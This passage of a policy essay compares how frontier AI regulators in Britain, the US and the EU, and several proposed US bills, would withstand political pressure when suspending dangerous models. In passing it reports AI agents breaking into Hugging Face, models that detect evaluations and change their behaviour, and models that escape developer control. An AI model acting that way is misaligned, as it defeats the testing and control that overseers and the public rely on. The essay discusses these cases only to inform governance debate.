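| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | Ministers and their department | The department's budget | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No statute of its own | Commerce Secretary | The department's budget | None |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act | European Commission | The Commission's budget | The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it |
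| Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | State laws | Voters | State budgets | Only by asking a court |

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Ministers could replace its director, cut its budget or close it without a vote in Parliament.

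The British government seemed unsure in autumn 2026 whether it wanted an AI law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Later in October the government added a clause to a cyber security bill already at a late stage. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

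Smith is a critic of the clause, but her description suggests that politicians, not the institute, would decide on the sanctions. A minister who used the power would also take a commercial risk. Smith cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Washington had already threatened British officials over Grok, so sanctions against an American developer would probably bring similar threats.

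CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by executive order (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In practice the reviews are less voluntary than they sound. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It also reports that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

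An informal system run from the White House gives the least protection against political pressure. If an official asks a company to hold back a model, nobody has to write down a reason, and the company has no order to challenge in court. If the official decides not to ask, the public will probably never learn of the decision.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous one. A developer that ignores the Commission's demands risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office is a department of the Commission, so the people who delayed Google's fine over trade concerns would also make the final decision on a model. Zenner and Koomen therefore want an independent agency to take over this work.

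By contrast, neither the president nor a governor can dismiss a state attorney general. The state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But an elected attorney general is also a politician, and may see a famous AI company as a good target before an election.

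### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, though members had proposed many. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have given CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July, after the OpenAI break-in, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a similar power and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

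Four proposals show the main choices. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan wrote to replace their June draft. Trahan revised it in November without Obernolte's formal support.

| Proposal | Who could dismiss the regulator | Who decides to block a model | What a court must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, and the president above them | Commerce Secretary | Nothing beforehand; afterwards it can cancel an order that was arbitrary or unlawful |
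| MONITOR Act | President, directly or through the Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | Nothing beforehand |
| SAFE AI Act draft | President, directly or through the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Nothing beforehand |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | President | A judge, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Secretary could fully or partly suspend such a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve help with a weapon, a crime committed without real human oversight, or a model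 that evades control. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this makes the power broader than it sounds, because the risk has to exist now but the harm could be years away.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary for AI security would write the rules and advise the Commerce Secretary, who could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The line says only that the Secretary appoints the under secretary, and it sets no fixed term or limit on dismissal.

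After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can do little to protect the officials at the top of this hierarchy from being fired. It might still be able to protect a junior official such as the under secretary, but that wouldn't protect a decision that someone else makes on the under secretary's advice.

The July bill does guard against one kind of political interference. Nobody in the federal government, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, and a developer could sue to stop any other attempt. A president who disliked a company could no longer block its model just by calling an official. But the bill, like the Pillsbury ruling, does not guard against pressure to go easy on a company. The president could still tell the Commerce Secretary to leave a dangerous model alone.

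Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would work like a licensing system, barring releases until the regulator approves them. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft would take 18 months to come into effect. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

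Of the four bills, only the one Anthropic circulated lets someone the president can't dismiss decide whether to stop a model. The government would have to show a judge an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He has a point. The president could still stop officials from going to court, so the judge would protect Anthropic and its rivals from hasty orders but couldn't protect the public if the government never asked for one. Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill, which would also have overridden some state laws.

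None of the four bills had passed by early December, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

### How the main designs would have fared

Developers' safety plans often name a test result at which the company promises to add safeguards. A law could go further and require the regulator to act whenever a model reaches a stated result. An official could then tell an angry president that the law left no choice. But Congress set a similar rule in the Delaney clause, and the FDA had to propose a ban based on a rat test whose result turned out not to apply to people.

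AI tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a good result may not mean much. A bad result should therefore count for more than a good one, but it should not automatically lead to a ban. It would be safer to require the regulator to publish a decision, with reasons, within a few days of a bad result. The regulator could still decide that the test was misleading, but it would have to explain that publicly.

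Public evidence made it harder for NHTSA to ignore Tesla, and parts of the July FRONTIER text also rely on publication. The largest developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each safety assessment within 30 days, and the Commerce Secretary would have to publish every final order and every decision to lift one. But the section on emergency orders doesn't require the Secretary to publish a refusal to act, even after an evaluator has reported an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could opt in to receive such a report, which is a useful safeguard if at least one of them is not from the president's party.

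The early drafts threatened the protection of having several enforcers more than any other. The June draft would have overridden a range of state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative" because of that provision. The narrower July text would have stopped states from setting their own rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for developers, but let them keep their general laws, including those on consumer protection and crime, and their rules on how people use AI. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups asked the Senate to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

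The evidence supports the groups' position. The Rome court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI because the GDPR had moved the case to a single authority in another country. An American law with only one federal enforcer would be more fragile than the GDPR, because the president can dismiss that enforcer. Developers would face higher costs if fifty states wrote different testing rules, but Congress could set one testing standard and let both levels of government enforce it. The July text would partly do this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

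Money matters more for AI testing than for most regulation because testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, or $300 million in total, according to Your AI Reference's news digest *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill reserves its strictest duties for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so CAISI's whole budget over three years would be at most 3 percent of what any one of them spent. Congress would also have to vote the money every year, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

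The effect of a budget cut would depend on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model stays on sale unless the government acts, so an underfunded regulator would stop fewer models. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, a model stays off the market until it is approved, so the same cut would delay the companies' products and give them a reason to lobby for more staff at the regulator, or for a waiver. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that a proposed pre-release check would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. If CAISI can't keep up, the politicians who cut its budget will face strong pressure to let models through unchecked.

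### Licensed private evaluators

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed private body that checks whether an AI system meets stated safety requirements. Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on IVOs for most of the testing. The idea appeals to legislators because the government doesn't have to hire the experts and a president can't dismiss a private evaluator.

States have moved first, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists their laws so far. California passed a scheme in September 2026 to certify evaluators, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut will choose up to five evaluators for a pilot programme. Illinois is the only state listed that requires the largest developers to undergo audits for catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER text would require such an assessment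 every six months.

Evaluators are in a weak position because they need the companies more than the companies need any particular evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues say that outside testing today usually happens when a developer invites evaluators in or pays them. The developer decides what they see, how long they have and often what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and disputes about publishing the findings began almost immediately.

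The market for evaluations is also tiny, with roughly five frontier developers by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. An evaluator that offends one of them could lose about a fifth of its possible customers, and the others would hear about it. The institute suggests that at this scale government testers might be faster and more independent. They would be freer from company pressure, but the president would have more influence over them, so legislators have to decide which influence is the greater danger.

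Licensing also exposes evaluators to political pressure again. Under the July text, the under secretary would grant licences and would have to revoke one if, for example, new technology had made an evaluator's methods "obsolete". AI changes so fast that an official could say this about almost any evaluator whose findings were unwelcome. Expert panels would advise on licences but not decide on them. The text also shields evaluators from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This immunity stops developers from silencing evaluators with lawsuits, but it also gives evaluators one less reason to be careful.

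The CMA's panel suggests a way to make evaluators harder to pressure. Its members could reject Microsoft's arguments because neither Microsoft nor the CMA's leaders could replace them with friendlier people mid-case. An evaluator would be in a similar position if a public body assigned it to a developer for several years and paid it from a levy on all developers. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates. They would not let evaluators decide which risks justify government action, which seems right because a private firm has even less claim than a regulator to decide that for the public.

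### A suspension and an objection

Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot with 300 million users will give real help with a biological weapon to anyone who phrases the request in a certain way. The government suspends the model. The next morning the president calls the order ridiculous and says millions of people need the chatbot for work.

The table follows the case under the July text of the FRONTIER Act and under an invented law that combines the protections that lasted best in earlier disputes. Days are counted from when the company receives the order. The invented law requires the regulator to go to court when two evaluators have reproduced a dangerous test result, and it lets state attorneys general go to court if the regulator doesn't. A judge may suspend a model for 14 days at a time, and the order has to list what the company must fix.

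| Day | FRONTIER Act | Invented court-order law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order | Judge suspends the model for 14 days |
| 1 | President objects and can dismiss the Secretary | President objects and can dismiss the regulator's head, but not the judge |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing | Company offers a fix and the evaluators repeat the test |
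| 14 | No deadline | Judge lifts the order or renews it |
| 40 | Latest day for the Secretary to rule after the hearing | |
| 45 | Order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final | |
| 135 | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | |

Under the FRONTIER Act, whether an order survives political pressure depends on the Commerce Secretary. The bill requires a Secretary who withdraws an order to publish a written decision explaining why it is no longer needed. But the Secretary could instead let a provisional order expire on day 45, and would then have to explain the reason only to committees of Congress. The president can replace a Secretary who holds firm, and nobody else is likely to have the right to sue to keep the order in force. The company can't challenge a provisional order in court while it is in force, except by arguing that the law is unconstitutional, so no judge would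 see the evidence for up to 45 days.

This dispute would rarely become public. A Commerce Secretary would call the White House before switching off a product that 300 million people use. If the president objected, the Secretary would probably not issue the order, and a count of regulators that backed down would miss the case.

The invented law would work differently on day 1. The president could still dismiss the regulator's head, and the new head could ask the judge to lift the order. But the government would have to explain in court what had changed since the day before, and an attorney general from California or Texas could argue the opposite. The company would have a strong reason to fix the fault, as Uber did, because that would be the quickest way to get the chatbot running again. A good fix could achieve this before the president's lawyers had made any progress in court, and the dispute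 would then count as settled on conditions.

The court-order law has weaknesses too. A judge who knows little about biology or AI may refuse a justified order, and may defer to a president who calls the matter national security. If the test raised a false alarm, 300 million people would needlessly lose a useful product for two weeks. Congress could also change the law, though it would have to vote in public. In Britain a panel like the CMA's could do the judge's job, because British law has no equivalent of the Slaughter ruling, but a government with a majority could abolish the panel.

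Under either law, a narrow order would cause less political conflict. The regulator could order the company to block requests about biology until it had fixed the fault, without restricting the rest of the chatbot. The July text allows this. It also requires each order to state what would end it, which is what made the Garante's nine demands useful. Most users would never notice such an order, and a president would have little reason to comment on it. A narrow order would not help if the danger came from the model as a whole, for example because it had tried to escape its developer's control.

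### Where the comparison is weak

Earlier regulators mostly dealt with harm that people could count, such as road deaths or crashes involving Tesla's software. A frontier AI safety body may have only a test result and an argument about what could happen. If it prevents a disaster, nobody will see that, but the users who lost a product will still be angry. The FDA was in this position when it proposed banning saccharin, and Congress overrode it within nine months.

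The difference is shrinking because AI agents have begun to cause harm in public. The "kill switch" bill followed the OpenAI break-in within days, and the coalition's September letter cited that summer's incidents as its main reason for binding rules. Laws and drafts differ on how much harm an event must cause to count as a critical safety incident. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft counted some events even if no one had been hurt, unlike the laws of California and New York.

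Mistakes may also be harder to undo. Congress could suspend the saccharin ban and wait for more research because even the FDA's worst estimate of the harm was limited. If a model helps somebody start a pandemic, the government can't undo the harm by withdrawing the model. This is an argument for letting a regulator act first and explain afterwards, provided that it does explain.

Frontier AI develops so quickly that several of the old remedies are less useful. Uber carried passengers for nine months while it made reforms, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. An order against one model would soon be obsolete, so the July text also applies to later models trained substantially on the suspended one. A long appeal would hurt a developer much more than it hurt Uber, because its rivals would keep improving. Courts and regulators would have to act within days, which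 few of them have ever done.

Secrecy weakens the protection a regulator gets from publishing its reasons. A regulator can't publish the exact request that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, so the public would have to trust its word against a popular company's. Some of the most dangerous models may never go on sale, because developers use them internally first. In its letter, the coalition complains that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If the government suspends a model the public has never heard of, a president can reverse the decision without anyone outside noticing.

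Governments also want to use these models themselves. The American government never needed the Teslas that NHTSA regulates for national defense, but it uses frontier models for military and intelligence work and fears that China will overtake it. Under the July text, the lawful activity of the federal government can't count as a catastrophic risk. A president could therefore have sincere reasons to keep a dangerous model running, and the regulator might lack the security clearance to judge whether those reasons were good.

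Finally, there are only about five frontier developers, so a rule for models above a certain size may affect only one company in its first year, and everyone will know which. Oversight is fairly easy to tell apart from interference when a rule covers a whole industry of carmakers, shops or food companies, but it is harder here. A senator who calls for a stricter threshold could be concerned about safety or attacking a competitor of a company in their state, and they could make the same argument in either case.

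### The case for a political decision

Some people will think an elected leader should decide whether to switch off a frontier model, because the decision could affect the whole economy, relations with other countries and the balance of military power. Democracies don't let independent commissions decide whether to go to war, however expert they are. Switching off a widely used model might be closer to that kind of decision than to recalling cars with faulty doors.

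Much of the decision is a matter of values. The July text defines acceptable risk as a level at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Scientists can estimate, though not very well, the chance that a model will help somebody make a weapon, but they have no special authority to say how many deaths are worth risking for faster medical research. Voters should be able to remove whoever gets that judgment wrong, which is what Chief Justice Roberts meant when he wrote about the president answering to the people. There would also be few enough of these decisions for a head of government to give each one proper attention.

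Americans don't seem eager to leave AI rules to politicians. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56 percent wanted independent experts to develop the rules. The survey came from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Voters can hold a president accountable only for decisions they can see. They can't punish a president for a suspension that the Commerce Secretary quietly decided against. They will also notice a missing chatbot at once but may never see the benefit of removing it, so even a conscientious president will feel more pressure to restore a model than to stop one. The earlier disputes also raise the problem of campaign money. Elon Musk, who controls an AI developer, helped pay for the campaign of a president whose agencies regulated his companies.

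Letting a regulator decide first and an elected leader overrule it openly can partly reconcile the two views. British merger law already allows this. In 2008 the business secretary cleared Lloyds' takeover of the bank HBOS despite the competition authority's concerns, because he thought the stability of the financial system mattered more. He had to give his reasons, and people have argued about them ever since. An AI law could let a president or prime minister restore a suspended model by a signed order that expires after 30 days unless the legislature approves it. A committee with security clearance could read any secret evidence.

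Such a rule would suit Britain and the EU better than the United States. An American president who can dismiss the regulator has little need for a formal override, and would use it only if private pressure were blocked. Congress could make private pressure harder by requiring the Commerce Secretary to sign and publish a decision on every report of imminent catastrophic risk, including a decision to do nothing. The president would still have the final say.
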